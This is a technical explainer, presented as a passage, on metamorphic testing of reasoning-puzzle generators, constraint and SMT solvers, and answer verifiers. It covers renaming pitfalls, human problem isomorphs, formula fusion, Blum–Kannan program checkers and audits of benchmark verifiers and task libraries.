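The last clause makes $x_2$ false. The first clause then requires $x_1$ to be false and the middle clause requires it to be true, so a formula with two solutions has become unsatisfiable. A solver that correctly reports this would appear to break the relation. To avoid the collision, the program can look up every replacement in a table built from the original names, or first rename every variable to a fresh temporary name. Replacing text can also go wrong when one name is part of another, since changing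 `x1` to `x3` also changes `x10` to `x30`.

Renaming a variable can change the meaning of a formula with quantifiers, even if no two variables in the original shared a name. The formula $\exists y\,(y > x)$ means that some number is greater than *x*, which is true for every whole number *x*. Renaming *x* to *y* gives $\exists y\,(y > y)$, which means that some number is greater than itself. Logicians call this variable capture, because the quantifier now binds a variable that used to be free. Renaming the quantified variable to *z* first avoids this and gives $\exists z\,(z > y)$. Similarly, renaming a Python variable to `sum` hides the built-in function of that name, so a later call to the function fails.

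Names can also carry information that the question needs. In the leg-counting task, replacing "crab" with the invented word "zorb" makes the question unanswerable, even if the replacement is consistent and the new name isn't already in use, because the solver has to know that crabs have ten legs. The tester must either state the fact in the question ("a zorb has ten legs") or choose a name with the same relevant properties, such as "lobster". Entailment questions in everyday language are riskier because it's easy to overlook a premise that every reader supplies without noticing. A reader concludes "I own a vehicle" from "I own a car", but the conclusion no longer follows once "car" is renamed to "zorb".

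Renaming can remove something useful even when the instance defines everything formally. A PDDL domain states the preconditions and effects of each action, so the correct plans don't depend on whether an action is named `move` or `a_0`. Belcamino and colleagues replaced all the names of actions, properties, objects and types with such symbols. They used the same replacement throughout a problem and its plan but chose a new one for every problem, so `a_0` could be a different action each time. Performance fell considerably, but the renaming had removed both the English meaning of the names and their consistency across problems. Using one set of meaningless names for every problem in a domain would separate the two effects. The researchers also trained a separate model on the renamed problems, so the comparison was not a metamorphic test of one model.

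### Drift in ordinary language

Replacing words in a question is risky because near-synonyms can differ in a way that affects the conclusion. Zhou and colleagues give an example with the premise "My car has four wheels" and the conclusion "I own a car." If the tester replaces "car" with "vehicle" in the premise only, the conclusion no longer follows, since the vehicle might be a quad bike. In their example, the model correctly changed its answer from "Yes" to "Unknown", but a test that expected the same answer would have counted this as a failure. They cite earlier large-scale studies in which relations based on rewording produced many false alarms.

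Their own method transforms the logical formula first and then translates it into English. This guarantees that the two formulas are equivalent, but the translation can still introduce an error. For example, a program might render (chat ∨ video) ∧ free as "The app has chat features or video features and is free." For an app that has chat features and costs money, the formula is false. But a reader can take the sentence to mean that the app either has chat features, or is free and has video features, and on that reading it's true. Putting the single condition first removes the ambiguity: "The app is free, and it has chat features or video features."

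If fixed templates produce the text, a program can parse each sentence back into a formula and check that it's equivalent to the one used to generate the sentence. When a language model does the translating, there is no fixed grammar to parse, so someone has to read a sample of the pairs, as Zhou and colleagues did with their reported violations. If a person wrote the source question and a program wrote the follow-up, the two also differ in style, and the source wording may never have matched its formula exactly. The tester can avoid this by translating the unchanged formula in the same way as the follow-up and using that text as the source.

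### The same answer, but a harder problem

Some transformations don't change the correct answer but make it harder to find. A violation still means that one of the replies is wrong, but the error may be due more to the new presentation than to a poor grasp of the logic.

Reordering the premises can make a problem harder without changing its answer. Suppose a simple program reads the premises *p*, "if *p* then *q*" and "if *q* then *r*" from first to last, drawing any conclusion it can as it goes. In this order it reaches *r* in one pass. In the reverse order it needs three passes, because it obtains only *p* on the first and *q* on the second. A language model doesn't follow this procedure, but it may also use a premise more easily when that premise comes after the facts it depends on.

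A transformation that makes a problem or its answer longer can also turn a correct solution into a wrong one, because the reply may be cut off at a length limit. Aditi allowed each reply at most 1,536 tokens, the pieces of words that language models read and write. Belcamino and colleagues allowed 2,048 and counted any plan that ran past the limit as a failure. Renaming can add length too, because a model may read a common name as one token and an invented one as several, so the follow-up can be both longer and less familiar.

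The change doesn't always make things worse. Aditi's three transformations all preserved the logic of the hardware code, and the two models responded differently:

| Change to the code | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions reordered | −2.9 points | +5.0 points |
| Names replaced with neutral ones | −1.0 point | +9.8 points |
| Redundant brackets added | −11.2 points | −4.1 points |

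The figures are changes in accuracy from starting levels of about 70% and 53%. With only 40 programs, the smallest differences could easily be chance. The large drop with extra brackets is less likely to be chance, but it's unclear whether the added length or the unusual style caused it. Replacing names helped one model and slightly hurt the other, so a tester can't label a transformation as harder or easier for every model.

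A tester can remove much of the problem by transforming the source instance too. If the source has ordinary names and the follow-up has names like `id_000`, the follow-up may be harder for every model. If the tester instead draws both versions at random from the same set of variants, neither is harder on average, so there is no systematic gap in accuracy. If the model's replies still disagree, its answer depends on which variant it saw. For names, the tester can draw both sets from the same pool, with similar lengths in tokens.

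### How people solve the same puzzle in disguise

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how rewording a problem changes its difficulty for people. They use problem isomorphs, which are puzzles with the same states and moves but different descriptions. Most of this work uses the Tower of Hanoi, in which three disks of different sizes sit on three pegs. The solver must get from one arrangement to another by moving one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. There are 3³ = 27 legal arrangements.

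Kotovsky and Kushmerick (1991), in *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty*, give the rules of two disguised versions. Both have three monsters of different sizes, each of which should end up with the right globe. In Monster Move the monsters pass globes to each other, and in Monster Change they change the sizes of the globes they hold. The puzzles correspond as follows, with the order of sizes reversed:

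| Tower of Hanoi | Monster Move | Monster Change |
|---|---|---|
| Disk | Globe | Monster |
| Peg | Monster | Size of globe |
| Only the top disk on a peg can move | A monster with two globes can pass on only the larger | If two monsters have equal globes, only the larger monster can change its globe |
| No disk can go on a smaller disk | No globe can go to a monster holding a larger globe | No globe can change to the size held by a larger monster |

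In a series of experiments that began in 1974, Hayes and Simon found that Monster Change took people about twice as long as Monster Move. Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon (1985) tried a wider range of versions. According to Kotovsky and Kushmerick, they found that some versions took up to 16 times as long as others, and that the original disks and pegs were the easiest. In *Thinking With a Mouse*, Lewis and Spoor (1993) give times that fit this ratio, under two minutes for the disks and half an hour for Monster Change, but they credit them to Hayes and Simon's 1977 study.

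Since the puzzles match move for move, the number of choices and the length of the shortest solution can't explain the gap. Kotovsky and Kushmerick attribute it to working memory. To check whether a move is legal in Monster Change, a person has to imagine a globe at its new size and then compare it with another monster's globe, which requires keeping more in mind than Monster Move does. When experimenters briefly showed people single moves to judge, people took longer the more objects they had to imagine.

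The extra time per move was still too small to explain the difference in total time. Most of that difference came from a long exploratory phase in which people made slow moves and got no closer to the goal. The memory load apparently kept them from planning even two moves ahead. Once they had practised the rules enough to plan, they finished quickly, at about the same speed in every version.

Lewis and Spoor dispute part of this account. They had 26 students solve the disk puzzle and Monster Change, some on paper and some by clicking on objects on a screen. The screen halved the time for Monster Change but didn't help with the disks. They think Monster Change is hard because real objects don't change size at will, so people can't easily picture the moves, and that the screen helps by showing the result of each click. Only six students worked on paper, and they averaged 42 minutes on Monster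 Change, against 14 minutes for a comparable group in the 1985 study. Because the groups differed so much, the exact ratios deserve little weight, but the disguised puzzle was much harder in all of these studies.

They also point out that the puzzles match only if one ignores illegal arrangements. Counting every order in which the disks could be stacked gives 60 arrangements instead of the 27 legal ones, and the monster puzzle has no equivalent of the other 33. However, people using real disks can see that a stack is illegal and never need to think about how to continue from there.

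Zhang and Norman (1994), in *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks*, call such differences the representational effect. One of their examples is that 73 × 27 is easier to work out than LXXIII × XXVII, although the numbers are the same. They distinguish rules that a person must remember from rules built into the objects. People don't have to memorise that a disk underneath another can't move, because the disk on top is in the way, but in the monster puzzles they have to remember the corresponding rule from the instructions.

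Changing only the characters seems to be much safer. In the 1970s, psychologists replaced the missionaries and cannibals of a river-crossing puzzle with elves and men, and found no measurable change in people's solution times or moves. Swapping Zoey and Riley is closer to this than to Monster Change. A language model's limits differ from those of human working memory, so either kind of change could affect it more or less than it affects people, and the tester has to measure the effect.

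### Validating a transformation

A tester can find most of these faults before running any model. The procedure below assumes that the transformation returns both the new instance and its answer map, as the function for CNF formulas in the previous section does.

1. Apply the transformation to the generator's structured data, before rendering, and render both versions with the same code. This avoids accidental replacements inside other words.
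2. Write down the conditions under which the relation holds, such as "all parts joined by the same operator" or "exactly one solution", and have the program refuse any instance that doesn't meet them. Keep count of the refusals, since they show how much of the task the test leaves out.
3. If the transformation has an inverse, check that it restores the original instance, just as `unmap_answer` must restore the original answer.
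4. Generate every instance up to some small size, find all the correct answers to both versions by trying every possibility, and check that the answer map turns one set into the other.
5. Turn the rendered text back into data where a parser can do it, and read a sample of pairs. Compare the lengths of the two versions in tokens.

The inverse test is quick but weak. It catches the faulty one-after-another renaming, which merged two variables and so can't be undone. It misses the mistake of adding 2 to every road length, because subtracting 2 restores the original lengths. It also misses an answer map that moves values in the wrong direction if the inverse map contains the same mistake.

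The exhaustive check catches both, and it needs only a few lines:

```
for x in all_small_instances():
    for op in all_operations(x):
        y, map_answer = transform(x, op)
        expected = { map_answer(a) for a in solve_by_brute_force(x) }
        assert expected == solve_by_brute_force(y)
```

Suppose a problem asks for the shortest routes from A to B on a map of three towns, with a road of length 1, 2 or 3 between each pair. There are 27 such maps, and adding 2 to the length of every road changes the set of shortest routes in four of them. In one of the four, the direct road has length 3 and the other two have length 1, so the detour is shorter before the change and the direct road is shorter after it. In the other three, the two routes are equally long before the change and the direct road is shorter after it. Testing all 27 maps finds all four cases, while testing ten drawn at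 random, with repeats allowed, would miss all four about one time in five.

For CNF formulas, the numbers are larger but still easy to handle. With three variables, there are 26 possible clauses if no clause uses a variable twice, and therefore 2,600 formulas with three different clauses. Applying all 48 renamings and flips to each formula gives 124,800 pairs, and brute force tries only eight assignments per formula. The solver must return all solutions. If the task has a tie-breaking rule, a second run can apply it to both versions and count how often the chosen answers don't correspond.

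Small cases can't reveal faults that appear only at larger sizes. The confusion between `x1` and `x10` needs at least ten variables, and a limit on reply length may matter only for long problems. So the tester should also generate some instances of the size the models will see and run a trusted solver on both the source and the follow-up. Listing every solution may be too slow at that size, but the tester can still map the source's answer to the follow-up and check that it passes the follow-up's verifier, then map the follow-up's answer back and check it against the source's.

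## What the method has found in solvers, and what it can guarantee

The validation procedure above ends by running a trusted solver, and a generator may use the same solver to compute its reference answers. A bug in that solver can then produce wrong reference answers that the validation misses. Researchers have applied metamorphic testing to several such solvers and found that some of the most widely used ones return wrong answers.

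### Constraint solvers

A constraint solver looks for values that satisfy a list of constraints, such as the Sudoku rule that the digits in a row must all differ. Each type of constraint has a propagator, which is code that removes values the constraint rules out. The solver alternates between running its propagators and guessing a value. A propagator that removes too many values can lose solutions, while removing too few usually just makes the search longer.

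*Metamorphic Testing of Constraint Solvers* (Akgün, Gent and colleagues, 2018) tests the propagators of the Minion solver by replacing one constraint with a table of all the combinations it allows. In one example, the constraint is $|x_1 - x_2| = x_3$, where $x_1$ ranges from −3 to 0, $x_2$ from 0 to 4, and $x_3$ is 0 or 1. Only the triples (−1, 0, 1), (0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1) satisfy it, so the follow-up instance lists these three instead of stating the equation. Both instances also require $x_1 \ne x_3$ and $x_2 = x_3$, because many bugs appear only when several propagators interact. Both have only the solution (0, 1, 1), but Minion runs different code to find it.

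A faulty propagator doesn't always lead to a wrong answer, so the test compares the two searches as well as the solutions. The table's propagator can remove every value that the constraint rules out. If the propagator under test is supposed to be equally thorough, the two searches must match at every step. If it is weaker, its search may include extra dead ends but must still reach the same solutions. The test combines an invariant relation on the solutions with an ordered relation on the searches. Akgün and colleagues prove that this combined relation holds when the solver tries variables and values in a fixed order.

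Until they introduced metamorphic testing in 2007, Minion's developers relied on small problems with answers worked out by hand. They added a new problem after every bug, but users kept finding more errors. Akgün and colleagues can't say how many bugs metamorphic testing has found, because developers run the tests while writing each propagator and fix the bugs before release. They report that released versions have had three known bugs since 2007 that produced wrong answers. One was in a constraint that nobody had added to the tester, and the others appeared only with values above $2^{30}$ or searches of more than $2^{31}$ steps, far beyond the size of the random tests.

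To measure the tester's sensitivity, they planted faults in the code for three types of constraint by changing a Boolean operator or deleting a line. They ran the tester ten times on each altered version. It found every real bug at least once, often within 25 tests, but it missed one bug in eight of ten runs of 1,000 tests each. It missed two others in six of ten runs of 100 tests, because those bugs only had an effect when other constraints had already fixed several variables.

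Errors can also arise before the solver starts, when software translates a readable description of the problem into the solver's input. *Breaking Constraint Modelling Languages with Metamorphic Testing* (Bleukx, Vanroose and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to the languages used for such descriptions.

### Fusing two formulas

Renaming the variables of a formula leaves its structure alone, so a solver may go through much the same steps as before. Winterer, Zhang and Su (2020), in *Validating SMT Solvers via Semantic Fusion*, instead build the follow-up formula out of two source formulas. Both sources must be satisfiable or both unsatisfiable, and the result is then the same. Take two satisfiable formulas about whole numbers:

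$$\varphi_1 = (x > 0) \land (x > 1) \qquad \varphi_2 = (y < 0) \land (y < 1)$$

The fusion has three steps:

1. Join the formulas with "and".
2. Introduce a new variable $z$ that stands for $x + y$. Rearranging gives $x = z - y$ and $y = z - x$.
3. Choose some occurrences of $x$ at random and replace them with $z - y$, and replace some occurrences of $y$ with $z - x$.

One possible result is

$$(x > 0) \land (z - y > 1) \land (z - x < 0) \land (y < 1)$$

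The source formulas have the solutions $x = 2$ and $y = -1$. Setting $z = 1$ gives every replaced expression its old value, so all four conditions hold. The same argument works for any pair of satisfiable formulas that share no variables. A solver that reports the fused formula as unsatisfiable must therefore be wrong.

Unsatisfiable formulas need more care. Suppose $\varphi_1$ is $(x > 0) \land (x < 0)$ and $\varphi_2$ is $y \ne y$. Applying the same three steps can give

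$$(x > 0) \land (z - y < 0) \land (z - x \ne y)$$

which is true for $x = 1$, $y = 1$ and $z = 0$. The fusion has accidentally removed the contradictions, because nothing forces $z$ to equal $x + y$. Winterer and colleagues therefore add $z = x + y$ as a further condition. They also join the two source formulas with "or" instead of "and", so the solver has to refute both.

They use other functions besides addition, and multiplication brings in a trap of the kind described in the previous section. If $z = xy$, then $x = z/y$ only when $y$ isn't zero. The standard language for SMT formulas allows any value for a division by zero, as long as the choice is consistent. One of their source formulas is $(1 + x) + 6 \ne 7 + x$, which is never true. Replacing the first $x$ gives

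$$(1 + z/y) + 6 \ne 7 + x$$

The condition $z = xy$ holds when $x = 1$, $y = 0$ and $z = 0$, but a solver may take 0/0 to be 5, and the inequality then becomes 12 ≠ 8, which is true. Adding only $z = xy$, as their general recipe does, would therefore produce a satisfiable formula labelled "unsatisfiable". Their worked example avoids this by also adding $x = z/y$ and $y = z/x$, which force the divisions to return the original values.

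The researchers spent four months in 2019 testing two widely used SMT solvers, Z3 and CVC4. They started from 75,097 formulas, mostly from a public collection also used in solver competitions, and generated about 800 million fused ones. They reported 57 bugs, of which the solvers' developers confirmed 45 and fixed 41. Twenty-nine of the confirmed bugs, 24 in Z3 and 5 in CVC4, made the solver give a wrong verdict on satisfiability. Eight of the Z3 errors had been present in a version released three years earlier.

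In one case both solvers reported that the same unsatisfiable formula was satisfiable. Differential testing would have missed this because both gave the same wrong answer. Fusion still depends partly on the solvers. Winterer and colleagues used Z3 to label the source formulas and CVC4 to check the labels, so if both solvers made the same mistake on a source formula, the result could be a false alarm.

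To see whether the substitutions mattered, they took the source formulas behind 50 of their reported bugs and joined them with "and" or "or", without the substitutions. This triggered only 5 of the bugs again. The comparison favours fusion because it includes only bugs that fusion had already found, but it shows that most of these bugs needed more than a longer formula.

Other techniques have produced far more bug reports. *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers* (2020) describes a year of testing that produced 1,092 bug reports for the same two solvers. Its method swaps operators in a formula, for example "less than" for "greater than". That can change the correct verdict, so the testers have to compare the solvers' verdicts instead of relying on a known relation. The campaigns differed in length and starting formulas, so their totals don't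 show which technique is better, but metamorphic testing clearly misses some bugs.

The solvers still have errors despite later fixes. *Once4All* (2025) tests Z3 and cvc5, the successor to CVC4, with formulas from generators written by a language model. It reports four wrong verdicts on satisfiability and six invalid solutions. Three of the Z3 bugs in the study had gone unnoticed for more than six years.

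Metamorphic testing can also find performance problems in solvers. *Metamorphic Testing for Floating-Point Performance Issues in SMT Solvers* simplifies each formula with up to two rewrites from a set of 51, then runs each solver five times on both versions and compares the running times. One rewrite replaces a negative number times zero with the zero's negation. In the worst cases, the simpler formula took 33.4 times as long as the original in Z3, 5.6 times in MathSAT, 4.5 times in cvc5 and 1.8 times in Bitwuzla. A generator that sets a time limit for its solver might therefore keep one version of a problem and discard an equivalent one.

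In these tests, source formulas from the verification of real programs exposed many more slowdowns than formulas generated at random from a grammar. A standard competition collection was of little use, because only 62 of its 43,076 files contained anything the rewrites could change.

### How many relations are enough

A tester who has found one relation for a generator needs to know whether to look for more. *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?* (2014) investigated this with five Java programs of 153 to 929 lines. Liu, Kuo and colleagues recruited university students with no experience of metamorphic testing, gave them three hours of training, and asked them to find as many relations as possible in 90 minutes per program. After the trainers removed the invalid ones, 99 different relations remained. Before the main experiment, these relations exposed three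 real faults in the published code of two of the programs.

The researchers fixed these faults, then used a tool to create 4,733 faulty versions of the programs, each with a single small change such as a different arithmetic operator. They compared three ways of detecting the faults, with about 1,000 test inputs each. One noticed only crashes. Another used the correct program as a perfect oracle, and the third used metamorphic relations. They scored a set of relations by how much of the gap between the other two methods it closed:

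$$M = \frac{n_{\text{relations}} - n_{\text{crashes}}}{n_{\text{oracle}} - n_{\text{crashes}}}$$

Each *n* is the number of faulty versions the method detected. A score of 0 means the relations detected no more faulty versions than waiting for a crash did, and 1 means they detected as many as the oracle.

| Program | Faulty versions | Relations found | Average number for a score of 0.9 | Score with all relations |
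|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 698 | 16 | 5 | 0.96 |
| Automaton minimisation | 1,660 | 16 | 4 | 1.03 |
| Multiple knapsack | 1,905 | 27 | 4 | 1.02 |
| Sparse matrix multiplication | 212 | 22 | 3 | 1.18 |
| Set cover | 258 | 18 | 6 | 1.00 |

Scores can exceed 1 because the relations create new test inputs, some of which expose faults that the oracle's random inputs miss. Single relations were much less dependable. Only 19 of the 99 relations scored at least 0.9, and 44 scored below 0.5.

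Liu and colleagues also tested whether choosing dissimilar relations helps. Four people with experience of the method grouped the relations by perceived similarity. The researchers then compared sets containing at most one relation per group with random sets. In 14 of the 20 combinations of person and program, the more varied sets found significantly more faults on average and gave steadier results. In the paper's summary, Liu and colleagues credit "diverse" relations with matching the oracle, but the figures of three to six in the table come from arbitrary sets, so they don't depend on anyone's judgment of similarity.

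These numbers are a reasonable starting point for a small generator or verifier, but the planted faults were all coding mistakes. Testers are less likely to catch a factual error in the generator if they believe it too, such as the crab's eight legs. The relations in the experiment also came from several people, and only 30 of the 51 sets that individual students produced reached 0.9.

Liu and colleagues use an analogy with polynomials to explain why so few relations were enough. Two different polynomials of degree at most *d* agree at no more than *d* points, so checking a few random inputs will almost certainly tell them apart. But this check requires the correct value at each input, which a tester without an oracle doesn't have.

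### A check with a guarantee

For some problems, random relabelling can even put a definite limit on the chance of missing an error. In *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, Blum and Kannan (1995) develop the idea of a program checker, which they first presented in 1989. A checker takes a program and one particular input, and may run the program on other inputs it chooses. It must accept a program that is always correct, and it must report an error if the program's answer to the given input is wrong. In both cases it may fail only with a small probability that the tester can choose.

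Their best-known example concerns graph isomorphism. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the nodes of one can turn it into the other. Suppose that a program says that *G* and *H*, which have the same number of nodes, are not isomorphic. The checker repeats the following test *k* times:

```
function check_not_isomorphic(program, G, H, k):
    repeat k times:
        source = G or H, each with probability 1/2
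        copy   = random relabelling of source, edges sorted
        expected = "yes" if source is G, otherwise "no"
        if program(G, copy) != expected:
            return "error found"
    return "no error found"
```

A program that is always correct passes every round, because a relabelled copy of *G* is isomorphic to *G* and a relabelled copy of *H* isn't.

Now suppose that the program was wrong and the graphs are isomorphic. Every relabelled version of *G* is then also a relabelled version of *H*, and random relabelling produces each version with the same probability from either graph. The copy therefore contains no information about which graph the checker chose. Whatever the program does, its answer matches the checker's secret choice with probability at most 1/2. The choices in different rounds are independent, so

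$$P(\text{the error escapes all } k \text{ rounds}) \le 2^{-k}$$

Ten rounds miss the error at most once in 1,024 attempts, and twenty rounds less than once in a million.

The earlier four-node ring shows where the 1/2 comes from. Let *G* be the ring 1–2–3–4–1 and *H* the ring 1–3–2–4–1. A faulty program answers "yes" only if the two edge lists are identical, so it wrongly reports that *G* and *H* are not isomorphic. The ring has three labelled versions, so the random copy is identical to *G* one time in three, whichever graph the checker chose. The checker therefore catches the program two times in three when it chose *G* and expects "yes", and one time in three when it chose *H* and expects "no", which averages to 1/2.

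A simpler metamorphic test would relabel *H* and repeat the question of whether it is isomorphic to *G*. A program that always answers "no" would pass that test every time. The checker catches this program in half of the rounds, those that compare *G* with a copy of itself, where the answer is "yes" by construction.

The guarantee depends on hiding which graph the checker copied. If the checker swapped only a few labels, the copy might still look more like one graph than the other. Keeping the edges in their original order could also reveal the choice, even if the nodes were relabelled, so the code above sorts the edges.

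When the program reports that the graphs are isomorphic, the checker uses it to build a pairing of their nodes. The checker marks a node of *G* by attaching a distinctive cluster of extra nodes, then attaches the same cluster to each node of *H* in turn until the program reports that the marked graphs are isomorphic. It repeats this with a different cluster for each remaining node until all the nodes are paired. It then checks directly that every edge of *G* corresponds to an edge of *H* and vice versa. If the checker can't complete the pairing, or if the edges don't match, the program has given at least one wrong answer.

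### Why most relations give no such bound

If a random metamorphic test exposes a particular error with probability *p*, then *k* independent tests all miss it with probability $(1-p)^k$. The graph checker guarantees that *p* is at least 1/2 whenever the answer being checked is wrong. For most relations, no positive lower bound on *p* is known.

In the worst case *p* is zero, as with the program that returns 2 sin(*x*), and a million tests reveal no more than one does. It can also be positive but tiny. The planted fault in Minion that went undetected in eight of ten runs of 1,000 tests fits a *p* of about one in 4,500, although ten runs allow only a rough estimate. A tester who didn't know about the fault and saw 1,000 tests pass could not have worked out that figure from the relation.

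The graph checker works because the question compares two objects. If the program wrongly reports that two graphs differ, it can do no better than chance at identifying which one a randomly scrambled copy came from. Most reasoning tasks have no second object to compare. When a solver reports that a single formula is unsatisfiable, the tester can rename the formula's variables at random, but the expected answer is always "unsatisfiable", so a solver that gives this answer to everything will pass.

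Fusing satisfiable formulas would expose that solver immediately, since the tester knows that the result is satisfiable. But an error that affects only certain combinations of operators may appear in one fused formula in ten or one in a billion, and the construction guarantees no minimum rate. If a solver reports that a formula is satisfiable, the tester can do better by requesting the values of the variables and checking them in the original formula.

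## Testing generators and verifiers

Even a perfect solver doesn't prevent mistakes in building an instance, rendering it as text or scoring the reply, and some generators have no solver.

### The test loop

To test a generator, draw an instance, transform it, recompute the reference answer and compare it with the mapped one:

```
function test_generator(make_instance, solve, transform, seeds):
    for seed in seeds:
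        x, stored     = make_instance(seed)
        y, map_answer = transform(x, seed)
        assert solve(x) == stored
        assert solve(y) == map_answer(stored)
```

Here `solve` is the generator's code for computing an answer. The first assertion only repeats that computation, so it catches little beyond a stored answer that no longer matches its instance. The second assertion is the metamorphic test. If an instance can have several correct answers, the tester replaces both comparisons with calls to the verifier.

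The testing loop needs a function that takes an instance and returns its answer. Many generators have no such function because they start from the answer. A grid puzzle generator, for example, may fill in a valid grid and then hide most of it. The tester can rotate the puzzle and the stored grid together, but has no separately computed answer to compare with the rotated grid. For such a generator, the tester has to supply a separate solver or look for relations that involve the verifier or the text.

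The verifier needs four assertions:

```
function test_verifier(score, x, y, map_answer, correct, wrong):
    for a in correct:
        assert score(x, a) == 1.0
        assert score(y, map_answer(a)) == 1.0
    for a in wrong:
        assert score(x, a) < 1.0
        assert score(y, map_answer(a)) < 1.0
```

The test needs separate assertions about correct and wrong answers because a single check that `score(x, a)` equals `score(y, map_answer(a))` would pass a verifier that gives every answer full marks, or one that gives every answer zero. The assertions about correct answers rule out the verifier that always gives zero, and those about wrong answers rule out the one that always gives full marks. The two lines about `y` catch a verifier that ignores the instance and compares each reply with a string left over from the source.

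The wrong answers used to test a verifier must be certain to be wrong. Changing one cell of a correct Sudoku grid always produces a wrong answer, because the new digit already occurs elsewhere in that row, but flipping one variable in a satisfying assignment may leave the formula satisfied. The wrong answers should also include outputs a policy might produce by chance, such as an empty reply, or a list of the given examples when the task asks for the rule behind them.

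Near misses, answers that are only slightly wrong, reveal more about a verifier than nonsense does. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) audited the official verifiers of six benchmarks for AI agents. One of these, τ²-bench, tests agents that handle customer requests, and each task's reference solution is a list of actions. The researchers removed one action from the list, or changed one value to a neighbouring one, to make an answer that must fail. They also added a harmless action, such as an extra lookup, to make an answer that must pass. The verifier judged every candidate correctly on 89 of 146 tasks. On another 33 it rejected an agent that did nothing but accepted at least one near miss, and on those tasks it caught only 53% of the near misses on average. On the remaining 24, the part of the verifier that compares databases couldn't tell a correct run from doing nothing. The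 verifier never rejected a harmless addition, so all its errors were too lenient.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether their test answers were varied enough. They deleted one check from the verifier and looked for any answer whose verdict changed. If there was none, no test answer depended on that check. This is mutation testing applied to the verifier, and it works just as well for Sudoku. If the tester deletes the line that checks the 3×3 boxes and every assertion still passes, the wrong answers need a grid with correct rows and columns but faulty boxes.

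### Rewriting only the answer

A tester can also keep the instance unchanged and rewrite only the reply. A correct reply of 0.5 stays correct when rewritten as 1/2 but becomes wrong when 1 is added to it. Xin (2026) used this idea in *Where the Verifier Fails* to test four programs that check mathematical answers. Two are configurations of the math-verify library, one set to read LaTeX formulas and the other to read plain expressions. The third cleans up the strings before comparing them. The fourth is a cascade that compares the strings, then the numerical values, and finally the algebra.

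Xin applied 43 transformations to 4,990 reference answers and collected 307,420 verdicts. The share of correct rewritings that each program accepted varied widely:

| Verifier | Correct rewritings tested | Accepted | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| String comparison | 28,570 | 95.2% | 0% |
| Cascade | 31,266 | 87.3% | 12.7% |
| math-verify, LaTeX | 31,266 | 79.9% | 0% |
| math-verify, plain expressions | 22,953 | 53.8% | 0% |

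Xin scored each program only on the kinds of rewriting it claims to handle. That is fair to the programs, but it means the percentages don't come from exactly the same tests.

Xin attributes 93% of the LaTeX configuration's failures to whitespace and punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer, but this figure depends on the mix of tests. About half of the rewritings for that configuration changed only whitespace or punctuation, and it rejected 37.2% of them. It also rejected 37.5% of the rewritings of sets, but there were only 634 of those. So punctuation isn't harder for this program than set notation. It accounts for most of the failures because Xin tested it far more often, although policies presumably also write more full stops than sets.

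The cascade never rejected a correct rewriting. All its failures were crashes or timeouts, and it never returned a verdict for sets or unreduced fractions. If crashes count as rejections, a verifier that crashes on every set will pass every assertion that it rejects a wrong set. Xin therefore counts crashes separately and reports no error rate where a verifier returned no verdicts, and a test loop should do the same.

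The cascade also accepted wrong answers. It treats two numbers as equal if they differ by at most one part in ten thousand, so it accepts an answer that is too large by 1 whenever the reference answer $g$ satisfies

$$1 \le 10^{-4} \cdot g, \quad\text{that is,}\quad g \ge 10{,}000$$

In Xin's tests it rejected every such answer below that threshold and accepted every one at or above it. The overall error rate of 16% is just the share of reference answers at or above the threshold. A tester who tried only small numbers would have found no errors. Requiring exact equality fixes this for tasks with whole-number answers.

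*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) uses differential testing for the same purpose. It compares a loose verifier with a stricter one on generated answers before training starts.

### An audit of two libraries

*Reasoning Core* (Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler, 2026) presents 50 generators. It also audits Reasoning Gym, the library that supplied the island puzzle, and SynLogic, a collection of generated logic puzzles.

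The researchers had large language models review the source code, generated questions, reference answers and verifiers, but didn't use metamorphic testing. Separately, a small model answered sample questions at the lowest difficulty settings, and the researchers treated every answer that got less than full marks as a possible defect. A stronger model and then a person examined these cases. The researchers never took a model's opinion as proof, so they reproduced each confirmed failure by hand, reduced it to a minimal example and wrote a regression test, which fails if the same defect comes back.

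The sampling step can flag a verifier only if some answer loses marks, so it can't flag one that gives every answer full marks. The audit still found such a verifier, presumably through the code review.

Sileo and colleagues confirmed material defects in 13 of Reasoning Gym's 105 generators and in nine SynLogic generators. They counted only defects that affect the default settings. They also left out generators that store one of several correct answers, reasoning that a better verifier could accept the others. In six Reasoning Gym tasks, though, the existing verifier rejects the alternatives. One is Survo, in which the solver fills a grid so that the rows and columns reach given sums. Its verifier compares the reply with the stored grid cell by cell. Counting these six tasks would raise the Reasoning Gym total from 13 to 19.

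The assertions about correct answers would expose the Survo problem if the tester had a second correct answer. The tester can use a symmetry to get one without solving the puzzle. If two rows have the same sum and no numbers filled in, swapping them changes the stored solution but not the puzzle. The new solution is also correct, but the verifier gives it less than full marks.

The counts don't show which collection is best. Sileo and colleagues point out that they corrected their own generators repeatedly during development but audited the other two collections only afterwards, and that the audits were neither independent nor blinded. They also audited only one version of each library, commit 49b0713 of Reasoning Gym and commit d8c527f of SynLogic. Later versions may behave differently, so anyone who trains on these tasks should test the version they have installed.

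### Defects that a relation would expose

Sileo and colleagues describe each defect precisely enough to work out which metamorphic relations would expose it, but confirming this would require running the tests on the code.

The question in **`game_of_life_halting`** is whether a pattern in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules, halts. The reference answer is the string "True" or "False". The verifier converts both the reply and the reference answer with Python's `bool` function, which returns `True` for every non-empty string, even "False". Every non-empty reply therefore gets full marks, including the wrong answer and arbitrary text.

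Negating the reply exposes a verifier that accepts everything. A yes-or-no question has one correct answer, so "True" and "False" can't both get full marks on the same instance. Such a verifier would pass a test that only rotates the grid, because it accepts every reply before and after the rotation.

Each **`family_relationships`** task contains a description of a family and a question about how one person is related to another. Suppose Anna is married to Ben, and Clara is Ben's mother. For the question "What is Anna to Clara?", the generator stores the answer "mother-in-law", which is what Clara is to Anna. The correct answer is "daughter-in-law".

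If the tester exchanges the two people in the question, the answer must become the converse relation. If the generator gets the exchanged question right, it stores "mother-in-law" again, which violates this rule because the converse of "mother-in-law" is "son-in-law" or "daughter-in-law". But if the generator also reversed the exchanged question, it would store "daughter-in-law". The two wrong answers would be converses of each other, so the test would pass. The solver that confused every sage with a fool went undetected in the same way.

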